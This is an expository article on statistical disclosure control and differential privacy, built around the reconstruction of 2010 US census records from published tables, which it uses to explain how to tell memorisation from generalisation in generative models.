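# Telling memorised training records from learned regularities in generative models

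## Disclosure control and the question about generative models

A generative model is a computer program fitted to a large collection of examples, called training items, so that it can produce new text, images or rows of data. Sometimes its output matches a training item exactly, and the people behind that item want to know whether the model has stored it. Similar concerns arose before generative models existed, because census offices and survey agencies have for decades published figures drawn from confidential answers. The field of statistical disclosure control developed to study when such figures reveal confidential information about a person.

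Suppose a hospital trains a language model on its case notes. A user types "Man, 62, heavy smoker for forty years, chronic cough, breathless on stairs. Diagnosis:" and the model continues "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease". One of the hospital's notes contains exactly those words. The model may have memorised that note, meaning that it holds information specific to one training item, beyond what the other items would have taught it. Or it may have generalised, meaning that its output follows from regularities shared by many training items. In that case, thousands of other notes pair heavy smoking and breathlessness with the same disease, and the model would have given the same answer without this patient's note. The output is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires comparing it with what the model would have produced if the note had been left out of training. Statisticians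 worked out this comparison for published tables, where the reasoning is easiest to follow.

### What agencies publish and what can leak

*Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) defines statistical disclosure control as the set of methods that reduce the risk of disclosing information on individuals, businesses or other organisations. Agencies have traditionally published tables. A frequency table counts people, for example the unemployed in a region, while a magnitude table adds up amounts, such as the turnover of all firms in one industry. Agencies compile both from microdata, files with one record for each person, household or firm, and they increasingly release microdata too. sdcTools' *Microdata*, the handbook's chapter on such files, distinguishes public use files, which rely entirely on protection applied to the data, from more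 detailed research files, which come with restrictions on access and use.

The handbook defines disclosure as someone learning something new about another person or organisation from released data. Six invented records will show the forms it takes. They cover every patient of a diabetes clinic who lives in one hamlet, and the clinic has removed the names.

| Record | Sex | Age | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
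| 1 | Female | 30–39 | None |
| 2 | Male | 40–49 | Kidney disease |
| 3 | Male | 40–49 | Kidney disease |
| 4 | Male | 40–49 | Kidney disease |
| 5 | Female | 60–69 | Eye disease |
| 6 | Female | 60–69 | None |

Sex and age are quasi-identifiers, attributes that can single out a person when combined. Suppose Anna is the only woman in her thirties in the hamlet. She is then a population unique, meaning that nobody else in the population shares her combination of quasi-identifiers. Any neighbour can therefore identify record 1 as hers, which is called identity disclosure, or reidentification.

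Ben is in his forties, and a neighbour has seen him at the clinic. Three of the released records fit him. The neighbour cannot tell which is his, but all three list kidney disease, so the neighbour learns Ben's complication. This is attribute disclosure, which means learning a confidential value about a particular person from released data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) points out that attribute disclosure can happen without reidentification, and that reidentifying someone discloses no confidential attribute if their record contains none.

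Membership disclosure means learning that a person's record is in the data. If the hamlet has exactly two women in their sixties, records 5 and 6 show that both attend the clinic. A reader can't tell which of them has eye disease, but can tell that both have diabetes, although no column mentions it. Domingo-Ferrer considers membership disclosure weaker than the other forms, except when everyone in the data shares a sensitive condition, as here.

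Publishing a table instead of the file would not protect Ben, because the neighbour needs only the number of men aged 40–49 with kidney disease (three) and without it (none). Agencies nevertheless long considered tables safer. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for the 2010 census, the United States Census Bureau published counts for single census blocks, some with one resident, but restricted microdata to a ten per cent sample and to areas of at least 100,000 people. Bureau staff later rebuilt individual records from the published tables, which invalidated the reasoning behind the two standards.

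### The methods of protection

Statisticians divide disclosure control methods into non-perturbative ones, which reduce the detail in the data but leave the remaining values true, and perturbative ones, which alter the values.

Suppression means withholding cells or whole tables that describe too few people. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) recounts that the Census Bureau suppressed tables covering fewer than five households in 1970. An agency usually has to withhold other cells too, because a reader could otherwise recover the missing one by subtracting the visible cells from the total.

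Sampling releases only some of the records, so a record that is unique in the file may match one that was left out. The smaller the sample, the less likely it is that a record unique in the file is also unique in the population. Top-coding replaces extreme values with a ceiling, so a woman of 104 appears as "85 or over".

Record swapping exchanges the records of similar households in nearby places. For the 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau was more likely to select the most exposed households, and it swapped each selected household with another that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. Every block kept its true total and voting-age populations, but its other characteristics became slightly wrong. Adding noise changes a value or a count by a random amount, so a published 3 may stand for a true 2 or 4.

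Two further methods, k-anonymity and l-diversity, set rules for the finished file. k-anonymity requires that every combination of quasi-identifiers in the file belong to at least k records. Ben's group satisfies this for k = 3, but his secret is still disclosed. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ten men of the same age, race and ethnicity in one postcode, all of whom have cancer. An attacker can learn that any one of them has cancer without knowing which record is his. l-diversity addresses this problem by requiring variety in the confidential attribute within each group, in its simplest form at least l different values. Records 5 and 6 satisfy this for l = 2, but Ben's group does not.

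*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy that is critical of the Bureau's newer methods, describes the strategy of 1970 to 2010 as keeping outsiders from inferring who gave a particular response. It finds no documented case in which an outsider revealed an identified person's answers from decennial census data. Jarmin and colleagues reply to such arguments that an attacker exploiting a breach has little reason to announce it, and that the Bureau's policy is generally not to confirm suspected breaches. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if it were strong evidence, a standard concerned only with identity would still pass the file that exposes Ben.

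### From Dalenius's ideal to the leave-one-out comparison

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a far stricter standard. Under his definition, a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics allow someone, by any route, to determine a value for a person more accurately than they could without them.

Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful release can meet this standard in general, because an attacker may have auxiliary information, meaning knowledge from elsewhere. In their example, a person's exact height is secret and a database yields the average height of women by nationality. An attacker who has heard that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman needs only the average from the database to work out her height, even if she is not in the database.

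The proof generalises the anecdote. Let *w* stand for the useful facts that a reader can learn from the release, and *y* for a secret of ℓ bits. Someone who knows both prepares a hint. They first distil from *w*, with the help of a random seed, a string *r* of ℓ bits that looks random to anyone who has not seen the release. They then flip each bit of *y* wherever *r* has a 1, and hand over the result together with the seed. To a person without the release the hint is practically noise. A person with the release knows *w*, recomputes *r*, flips the same bits back and has the secret. In the simplest version of the theorem, where the reader recovers all of *w*, the reader's chance of success exceeds that of someone who holds only the hint by at least

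1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ).

Here γ bounds the chance that the data contain no secret of the required length, μ bounds the chance of finding a secret from the release without any hint, and η measures how far *r* falls short of true randomness. All these terms can be small, so the advantage can be close to 1. The construction needs *w* to contain enough information that the reader could not have guessed beforehand. This is roughly what makes a release useful, so an agency could avoid this result only by publishing nothing of interest.

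Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is arguably contrived, but the same problem arises in ordinary science. Abowd and Hawes take an example from a 2013 paper by Dwork and Pottenger. A study that began with 187,866 men in 1952 produced the first published statistics linking cigarette smoking to death from lung cancer. A man born in the 1980s who smokes today pays more for life insurance because of that link. By Dalenius's definition, the study disclosed something about him, even though it took place before he was born. A rule strict enough to prevent that disclosure would also have stopped anyone from publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer.

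The solution was to change the comparison. Dalenius compared what an attacker knows after publication with what the attacker knew before. The leave-one-out comparison is between what an attacker can infer from a release that used a person's record and what the attacker could infer from the same kind of release prepared without it. Jarmin and colleagues call these the actual world and the counterfactual world. For the smoker who took no part in the study, the two worlds are identical, so there is no breach. For a participant, some of what an insurer can infer comes from the general finding and some may come from the participant's own record, and only the part that depends on the record counts as disclosure.

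Abowd and colleagues illustrate this with Lincoln County, West Virginia, where the 2020 census counted 20,463 residents, 96.7% of whom identified as White alone. Anyone who reads that figure can guess that a particular resident, "Jane Doe", is White, and will be right 96.7% of the time. The guess concerns a personal characteristic, but it hardly depends on Jane's own census response. It would be just as good if she had never answered, because removing any one resident changes the county's percentage by less than five thousandths of a percentage point.

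The same guess is wrong for the 675 or so residents who gave some other answer. To name their race correctly, an attacker would need more than the county percentage. If the published tables supplied that information by exposing these residents' own responses, the attacker would guess their race more accurately in the actual world than in the counterfactual one. High accuracy alone is therefore a poor sign of disclosure, since an attacker may be right about 97% of the county without having learned anything from anyone's form. An attacker who is right about even a handful of unusual residents may have learned a great deal from their forms.

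### The objection that the harm is the same

Some researchers think this holds publishers responsible for too little. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) take up the computer scientist Graham Cormode's argument that a release creates a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate inference about someone's personal life, whether or not that person's data went into it. They add that such inferences can be accepted as "science" only when the attacker already knew the pattern in the population. If the attacker learned the pattern from the release, the release has made the person worse off, as with the smoker who pays a higher premium.

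Jarmin and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Hotz and colleagues, who would measure absolute risk, the probability that an attacker ends up with the right confidential value. They reply that this measure mixes sources of knowledge that an agency needs to keep apart. In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was White alone, so anyone who knows that a person lives in Montana can guess that person's race with 89% accuracy, and an absolute measure would include this basic demographic knowledge in the risk. Worse, a neighbour may already know a good deal about the family next door. If the agency then publishes only a heavily distorted national head count, the neighbour's probability of being right is still high, so the absolute risk is high even though the neighbour learned nothing from the release.

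They do accept that general findings can hurt people. They think an agency should weigh that harm when deciding whether to publish on a sensitive subject at all, and should keep that decision separate from the protection of individual answers. Cormode's point still holds as a point about harm, but it does not undermine the leave-one-out comparison as a test of where an inference came from. The hospital patient may have excellent reasons to dislike a model that infers lung disease from smoking habits, but deleting the patient's note before training would have prevented the output only if the model had memorised the note rather than generalised.

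### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the leave-one-out comparison into a limit that a publisher can guarantee in advance. Dwork and Naor give the definition, which they credit to Dwork and McSherry. Let *K* be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a data set and produces a release. *K* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in at most one record, and for every set *S* of possible releases,

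Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). Either data set can be *D*₁, so the limit applies in both directions. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so a participant can be nearly indifferent to taking part. With ε = 1 it is about 2.7. With ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the guarantee on its own gives very little protection.

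The hamlet example shows how noise can satisfy the definition. The true number of men in their forties with kidney disease is 3, or 2 without Ben. Suppose the clinic publishes the count plus a random error *x* drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is (ε/2) × exp(−ε|*x*|), so large errors are rarer than small ones. For any published value *v*, the density is proportional to exp(−ε|*v* − 3|) with Ben's record and to exp(−ε|*v* − 2|) without it. The distances from *v* to 3 and from *v* to 2 never differ by more than 1, so the two densities never differ by more than a factor of exp(ε). A reader who sees the published number can therefore draw only a limited conclusion about whether Ben's record was there, whatever else they know.

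Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, and Laplace noise is only one way to obtain it. Its limits on risk accumulate predictably over successive releases, so an agency can keep a running account of the total. Abowd and Hawes compare the innovation to double-entry bookkeeping. Dwork and Naor say that a harmful disclosure can still occur, but differential privacy guarantees that the presence of the person's own data will not be the cause.

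The definition has a weakness in cases like Ben's because it concerns only one record. For *c* people together, the factor grows to exp(*c*ε). Removing Ben's record from the clinic's original file leaves two men in their forties, both with kidney disease, so the neighbour would probably still guess right about Ben. The ten men with cancer raise the same difficulty. Jarmin and colleagues doubt that the inference about them is a general one, because ten people are too few. Yet removing one man leaves nine others with the same diagnosis, so the guess about the tenth barely changes. There is no set number of people at which a shared secret becomes a regularity. The same problem arises in generative models whenever several training items contain the same passage, since removing one copy leaves the others.

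### A generative model as a release

A trained model is also a product made from records that may be confidential. Jarmin and colleagues include a deep learning model, along with tables and regression coefficients, among the things an agency might release. Domingo-Ferrer distinguishes releasing a model from publishing a file, because a file exposes its records directly, whereas someone who has only a model must mount an attack to infer anything about the training data. He argues that European regulation overstates the danger by treating the two kinds of release as comparable. How much an attack can extract has to be determined by experiment, and understanding the experiments requires knowing what a model contains and how it generates text.

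A language model consists of numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training goes through the training items and adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that come next in each item. Any information the finished model retains about an item is in the parameters, mixed with the influence of all the other items, and not in a stored list.

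The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening part of a text, the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The continuation under study is the suffix, and its probability is a product. For a suffix of *n* tokens *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ,

P(*s*₁ … *s*ₙ | prefix) = P(*s*₁ | prefix) × P(*s*₂ | prefix, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | prefix, *s*₁ … *s*ₙ₋₁).

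In the hospital example, suppose the four words of the diagnosis are one token each, with probabilities 0.70, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.99. The probability of the whole suffix is about 0.65, and almost all the uncertainty is in the first word. After "chronic obstructive", the rest follows from medical usage, so a model could complete the phrase without having been trained on this patient's note. Longer suffixes quickly become improbable, even when each token is likely. For example, fifty tokens with probability 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.005.

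A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the prefix and repeating. (With some settings, the program always takes the most likely token instead.) A suffix with a probability of 0.005 will seldom appear in a single attempt, but it has a better than 99% chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts. Whether anyone observes a match therefore depends partly on how many times they try, so the probability of the suffix is a steadier measure than a count of matches. The parameters of models of images and table rows also determine a distribution over possible outputs, and sampling draws from it, although the probability of a particular image can be hard to compute.

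The forms of disclosure do not all apply equally well to generated data. Identity disclosure requires a released record that someone can attach a name to, and a generated row need not be anyone's record. *Anonymize or synthesize?*, a study of methods for sharing heart failure data, makes this point about artificial records in general, and warns that attackers can still use them to infer attributes and membership.

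The definition of differential privacy, with its leave-one-out comparison, applies unchanged to a generative model if *K* is the training procedure and its output is the set of parameters. For a single training item, a simpler test is to compare the probability the model assigns to the suffix with the probability it would assign after training on everything except that item. If the diagnosis has a probability of 0.65 with the patient's note in the training data and 0.64 without it, the other notes account for nearly all of that probability. If the suffix is instead the patient's nine-digit telephone number, and its probability is 0.65 with the note and one in a billion without it, the model has memorised the number, since no regularity in other people's notes could have produced it.

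The second figure in each pair is hard to obtain because it requires a new training run without the item. Researchers have retrained models with and without selected texts, but doing this for every item in a large collection is infeasible. The Census Bureau had the same problem with people instead of texts. Abowd and colleagues describe the exact comparison as computationally intractable, because it would mean deleting one person, swapping and tabulating the whole file again, repeating the attack on the new tables, and then doing the same for everyone else in the country or at least a meaningful subset. They instead used guessing baselines, which are the success rates of someone who knows the make-up of a block but has no access to the individual's record.

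## Rebuilding the 2010 United States census from its published tables

Before Census Bureau staff could measure how much their tables exposed, they had to rebuild individual people's records from the published counts. This process, called reconstruction, gave them something to compare a guessing baseline with. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that reconstruction can succeed even when the publisher deliberately makes every count slightly wrong.

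### The theorem of Dinur and Nissim

Suppose a clinic's confidential database is a string of *n* bits, one for each patient, where 1 means the patient has kidney disease and 0 means they don't. An attacker knows who the patients are but not their bits, and asks how many patients in various subsets have the disease. The clinic answers each question with an error of at most *E*.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of a limit on the attacker's error. The attacker asks about all 2ⁿ possible subsets, then looks for any string of bits that fits every answer to within *E*. At least one such string exists, because the true one fits, and every string that fits differs from the true one in at most 4*E* places.

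A candidate string that is wrong about more than 4*E* patients cannot fit the clinic's answers. Its errors are either sick patients marked as healthy or healthy patients marked as sick, so one of these two groups must contain more than 2*E* people. Suppose it is the sick patients marked as healthy. The attacker has asked about every group, including this one. Its true count is above 2*E*, so the clinic's answer is above *E*. The candidate implies a count of 0, which is more than *E* away from the answer, so the attacker can rule it out. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 50, the attacker recovers at least 800 of the bits.

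Nobody could ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that asks about random subsets and needs a number of questions only proportional to *n*. It lets each unknown bit take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming, a fast standard method, to find values that fit the answers, and then rounds them. This attack needs more accurate answers because the number of wrong bits can grow with the square of *E*. It works well only when the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is 1,000 for a database of a million people. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, consider errors of that size acceptable in many situations.

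The theorem concerns large numbers of accurate counts over varied, overlapping subsets, so it is narrower than *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) suggests when it calls the theorem the "death knell" for the methods that agencies typically use. Some kinds of count resist the attack. For example, a publisher can release a histogram, which puts each person in exactly one category, and satisfy differential privacy with errors well below √*n*. The attack also recovers only the file that the publisher used to compute the answers. If the clinic alters its records before counting, the attacker gets the altered records.

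A high share of correct bits does not prove disclosure, because guessing can also produce one, as in Lincoln County. A release that prevents reconstruction may also still be unsafe. For example, a clinic could discard a random half of its records and answer queries from the rest. No attacker could then recover the discarded half, but the patients in the other half would have no protection.

### Turning the tables into equations

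Only a trial can show whether a real census publishes enough counts of the right kind to reconstruct people's records. The Census Bureau had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census in 180 table sets. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of these sets, 18 for census blocks and 16 for tracts, which are larger areas that each contain many blocks, to try to recover every person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). Respondents could tick one or more of six race categories, which gives 63 possible combinations. Together, the block tables show age in 38 bands: single years up to 21, bands of two to five years after that, and a last band for everyone aged 85 or over. The tract tables show single years up to 99.

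The method starts from a list of every possible type of person, such as a non-Hispanic White man aged 27 in a particular block. There are about 161 billion types across the inhabited blocks of the country. For each type *i*, let *x*ᵢ be the unknown number of such people. Every published count is then a sum of some of these unknowns. The number of Black women aged 30–34 in a block, for example, is the sum of *x*ᵢ over all the types that fit the description. Together the counts form the system

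**A** **x** = **c**, where every *x*ᵢ is 0, 1, 2, …

Here **c** is the column of published counts, and each row of **A** has a 1 for every type included in that row's count and a 0 for the rest.

The system has far more unknowns than equations, so it would have infinitely many solutions if the unknowns could take any value. But each unknown is a count of people, which must be a whole number and can't be negative, and this rules out most of the candidates. Zeros are especially informative because when a published count is 0, every unknown in its sum must be 0 too, and the tables for small blocks consist mostly of zeros.

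Integer programming finds whole-number solutions to linear equations and inequalities, and commercial software does it routinely. Abowd and colleagues solved one integer program for each tract, using the equations for the tract and all its blocks. They also ran a second version that used only the block tables and solved each block separately. In both versions they gave the software no criterion for ranking solutions and kept the first one it found.

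### Two blocks worked by hand

In the published tables, one block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident. The race table shows one person, who is White. The table of sex by age for White residents has its only entry under men aged 25–29, and the ethnicity table shows nobody of Hispanic origin. Combining the three tables gives the record of a non-Hispanic White man aged 25–29, which no single table contains in full. Abowd and colleagues find this more concerning because it takes no software, so more people could do it.

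A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that four were White, twelve were Black and none was Hispanic. Other tables break the residents down by sex and age, both overall and separately for White and Black residents. Setting these counts side by side gives the following.

| Sex and age | Everyone | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
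| Male, 30–34 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 45–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 55–59 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Male, 67–69 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Female, 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 30–34 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 35–39 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 45–49 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Female, 55–59 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Female, 70–74 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Female, 75–79 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some entries require a small inference. The table for Black residents has one boy aged 0–4, with no exact age. The table for everyone has only one boy in that range, and he is 1 year old, so the two must be the same child. For the three women aged 55–59, the equations are *w* + *b* = 3 and *w* = 1, so *b* = 2. No other set of 16 records fits all the tables.

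The man aged 67–69 is the only White male on the block. Three quarters of the residents are Black, so someone who knew only the make-up of the block would guess that he is too. But anyone who has rebuilt the records and knows his name, address, sex and age can find him listed as White. Without his record, the tables would have shown no man of that age on the block and would not have revealed his race. The program also gave his exact age as 68, but the proof of uniqueness covers only the age band.

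### How far two reconstructions can differ

Larger blocks often have several solutions, and an attacker who finds one needs to know how wrong it could be. Abowd and colleagues therefore measured what they call solution variability. Let *R*ᵢ be the number of people of type *i* in the reconstruction that the software found, and *R*′ᵢ the number in some other reconstruction that fits the same tables. For an area with *N* people, the solution variability is

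100 × max Σ |*R*ᵢ − *R*′ᵢ| / 2*N*,

where the maximum runs over every other reconstruction that fits. Changing one record lowers the count of one type by 1 and raises another by 1, which adds 2 to the sum, so dividing by 2*N* gives the share of records that differ. Suppose the tables for an invented block of ten people left open which of two men, one White and one Black, was Hispanic. The alternative solution would change four counts by 1 each, and the variability would be 4/20, or 20%. Two of the ten records would be in doubt.

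A second integer program finds the maximum by searching for the solution furthest from the one already found. Every solution lies within that distance of the first, so any two solutions differ by at most twice that distance. To make the search feasible for the whole country, the team loosened the tract equations, requiring only that no block contain more people of a given description than its tract. This allows some solutions that the full equations would exclude, so the true variability is probably lower than the published bounds.

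Solution variability was zero in 70% of inhabited blocks, meaning each had a single solution. These blocks held only 97 million people, just under a third of the population, because most of them were small. Among blocks with fewer than ten residents, 99.5% had only one solution, compared with about a third of blocks with 50 to 99 residents and 3% of those with 250 to 499. Across the country, any two reconstructions can differ in at most 20.1% of records, counting a record as different if even one characteristic differs.

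These figures all use age bands. Sex and age band never vary across the possible reconstructions, because two of the block tables give the exact number of males and females in every band. Only race and ethnicity remain uncertain. Adding tables can only narrow the possibilities. An earlier run without two of the race tables established a unique solution for 82.9 million people, 14.3 million fewer than with those tables included.

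An outsider can do every one of these calculations with public data.

### The rebuilt file is the swapped one

The Bureau could also check the result against two of its confidential files. One holds the respondents' answers after routine editing. The other is a copy that the Bureau made by record swapping and used to compute all the published tables. The figures below show the share of records that agree on all five characteristics. Some of the agreement would arise by chance.

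| Files compared | With exact age | With age in bands |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt and edited answers | 46.6% | 91.9% |
| Rebuilt and swapped | 48.5% | 95.2% |
| Swapped and edited answers | 96.3% | 96.4% |

A reconstruction can recover only the swapped file. When the equations have one solution, the record is certain to be in that file, but the household at that address may have given different answers. The difference is largest in the smallest blocks, where the Bureau swapped most. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the rebuilt records agree with the swapped file 99.9% of the time, but with the edited answers only 74.0%. The man in Yankton could be someone who lives in a nearby block, if the Bureau exchanged his record with the real resident's.

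Nationwide, though, swapping changed these characteristics in fewer than 4% of records. Putting the data into tables was supposed to add further protection, but Jarmin and colleagues point out that it added none in blocks with only one solution. In those blocks, only swapping still protected the answers of small populations from an attacker. The Bureau's own rules for microdata would have forbidden it to publish the swapped file in such detail.

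### The objection that many databases fit

The main technical objection is that a set of tables rarely determines a unique file. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, illustrates it with a tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, where 13 non-Hispanic Black men aged 25–29 lived in nine different blocks. The block tables give only their age band. The tract table shows that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29, but not which of them lived where. There are 13 ways to place the man of 25, then 792 ways to place the men of 26 among the remaining twelve, and so on:

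13 × 792 × 10 × 3 × 1 = 308,880.

Muralidhar then built ten different versions of the records for all 338 men in that age band in the tract and matched each version to an invented list of names. On average, two versions gave the same name to the same record only 16% of the time. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer conclude that picking one compatible file out of many is not reconstruction in Dinur and Nissim's sense, because Dinur and Nissim's theorem bounds the error and the Bureau had offered no such bound.

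The bound on solution variability shows how little the 308,880 arrangements differ. In all of them, each block contains the same number of non-Hispanic Black men aged 25–29, and the only difference is which man has which exact age. (The total also counts some files more than once, because four of the men shared a block and swapping their ages leaves the same set of records.) Since solutions can be nearly identical, how far apart they can be is a better guide than how many there are.

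Muralidhar also used the largest block in his tract as an illustration, and Jarmin and colleagues add that it had 450 residents, when the average inhabited block had 50. Muralidhar's objection is right about exact age for adults, as the 46.6% agreement confirms. It does not affect people aged 21 or under, for whom the bands are single years, or the banded records in the blocks with a unique solution. It has some force for the other 211 million people, though the 20.1% bound limits how much.

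Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also argue that an agency can prevent reconstruction without differential privacy. They say that comparing the Bureau's new method with the swapping used in 2010 is unfair to swapping, because the 2010 tables kept the total and voting-age populations of every block exact, while the new method kept only state totals exact. They also propose that the agency alter its records before tabulating them, so that an attacker would rebuild only the altered file.

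Neither side disputes that coarser geography makes reconstruction harder. Jarmin and colleagues name the exact block totals as one reason so many blocks have a single solution. The two sides disagree about what the remedy would sacrifice. In *Comment to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023)*, Garfinkel (2023) defended differential privacy as the only realistic choice for the 2020 census. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer replied in *A Rejoinder to Garfinkel (2023)* that the older methods remain viable. Abowd and colleagues tested heavier swapping and the 1980 suppression rules, and found that these either failed to protect confidentiality or damaged the statistics too much for drawing voting districts.

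The Bureau altered the 2010 records before tabulating them. This protects people only if the altered file differs enough from the original, and the two differed little, since the altered file agreed with the edited answers for 96% of records.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the U.S. Census Bureau's parent department, issued an order banning random changes to the data, including swapping and synthetic records. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that new products may use only coarsening (broader categories or rounding) and, as a last resort, suppression. The Bureau describes this as a positive shift towards accurate statistics.

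Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that coarsening can fail even when every published total covers more than one firm. In her example, each of two towns has one brewery and one bottling company. An agency publishes the number of employees by town (17 and 28) and by type of business (32 in brewing and 13 in bottling), so each total combines two firms. Many combinations of firm sizes fit these totals. But suppose the agency also publishes a total of 20 for the two publicly owned firms, which are the brewery in the first town and the bottler in the second. Adding the totals for the first town, brewing and the public firms gives 69, which counts the first brewery three times and every other firm once. All four firms together have 45 employees, so the difference of 24 is twice the size of the first brewery. That brewery therefore has 12 employees, and the sizes of the other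 three firms follow by subtraction. Rounding the totals would make these equations inexact, but it would also put the agency back in the setting of Dinur and Nissim's theorem, where every answer has a bounded error.

### Why no such proof exists for a neural network

An outsider can prove that a rebuilt census record is in the swapped file without seeing that file, for three reasons. First, the outsider knows the rule that turned records into tables, and the rule is linear, so each person adds a fixed amount to each count. Second, the published counts are exact sums over the swapped file, so a candidate file that misses any count by even 1 is wrong. Third, each record has few possible values. The 38 age bands, two sexes, 63 race combinations and two ethnicities allow 9,576 possibilities for a person in a given block, and the zeros in the tables eliminate most of them.

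A language model that consisted only of a published table of how often each word follows each other word in the training texts could meet most of these conditions. Every entry would be a sum over the texts, so an integer program could in principle search for collections of texts that match the table.

How a patient's note changes a neural network's parameters depends on their values when training reaches it, and so on all the notes that came before. The finished parameters are therefore not a sum of fixed, separate contributions that a solver could take apart. To check whether a proposed set of notes would produce those parameters, an attacker would have to train a model on that set. This would require detailed knowledge of the developer's training procedure, which companies often don't disclose.

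Even then the comparison would seldom be exact. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the items in random order, so two runs on identical data generally end with different parameters. A mismatch therefore does not rule out the proposed notes the way a wrong count rules out a proposed block. Ted argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that noise in published statistics likewise forces an attacker to work with probabilities and baselines instead of solving equations. Someone who can only send prompts to a model has even less information, because they see sampled text and not the parameters.

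There are also usually too many possible values to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different passages of fifty tokens. The nine-digit telephone number in the hospital example is one exception, because a tester could have the model assign a probability to each of the billion possibilities. But even if one number were far more probable than the rest, the true number could still be a different one without violating any equation.

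Muralidhar's objection therefore applies more strongly to neural networks than to the census. Many different collections of training items could produce indistinguishable models, and no calculation like solution variability bounds how much those collections might differ. A researcher who suspects memorisation has to check the output against the training data itself before trying a leave-one-out comparison.

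## How much of the census reconstruction was guesswork

A rebuilt census record may match a real person by chance. A large block probably has a 40-year-old man in it, so a guess that one lives there will probably be right. Critics of the Census Bureau argued that most of its matches happened this way. To answer them, Bureau staff had to work out how accurate guessing could be, and for which people.

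### Matches expected by chance

In 2021 the Census Bureau reported in court papers that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity (46.6% in its later version). In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never compared this rate with a null model, a calculation of what luck alone would produce. They suspected chance because the match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. Small blocks should be easier to reconstruct, but a large block has more people whom a wrong record can match by accident.

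To measure the effect of luck, they simulated 10,000 blocks and filled them with people whose age and sex they drew at random from the national distribution. The block sizes followed those of the 2010 census, weighted by population. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex and searched for each one in every block. They found a match 52.6% of the time. In a block of about 250 people, the size the average person lives in, the figure was 75.8%.

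Race and ethnicity are easier to guess because neighbours tend to be alike. Giving everyone the commonest race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people. Ruggles and Van Riper multiplied the two rates:

0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.409.

Someone who had never seen the block's age tables would therefore match a real person on all the characteristics 40.9% of the time. The Bureau's rate was 46.48%, and Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that its method performs little better than "a roll of the dice".

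Ruggles and Van Riper's argument is weakest for small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau matched just over 20% of records, while random draws matched even age and sex only 2.6% of the time. They reply that the tables give most ages in five-year bands, and that picking at random within a band gives the exact age about one time in five. Their reply explains the Bureau's errors, but it assumes the tables had already supplied the person's sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

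They also point to an experiment in which Bureau staff swapped half of all households with households in other blocks before repeating the reconstruction. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, so they argue that most of the matches must be accidental. But a later experiment by Abowd and colleagues produced a larger drop than purely accidental matches would explain. When the share of households swapped rose from 5% to 50%, agreement between the rebuilt records and the edited answers fell from 46.8% to 32.7%, or from 91.1% to 62.6% with age in bands.

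### One match for each real record

Ruggles and Van Riper counted a match whenever a block contained anyone with the right combination, even if an earlier guess had matched the same person. This is called matching with replacement. The Bureau matched without replacement. For each rebuilt record in turn, its program looked for a real record with the same characteristics and, if it found one, removed both from the search. Abowd and colleagues say that matching with replacement leads to spurious match rates, and they give Ruggles and Van Riper's as an example.

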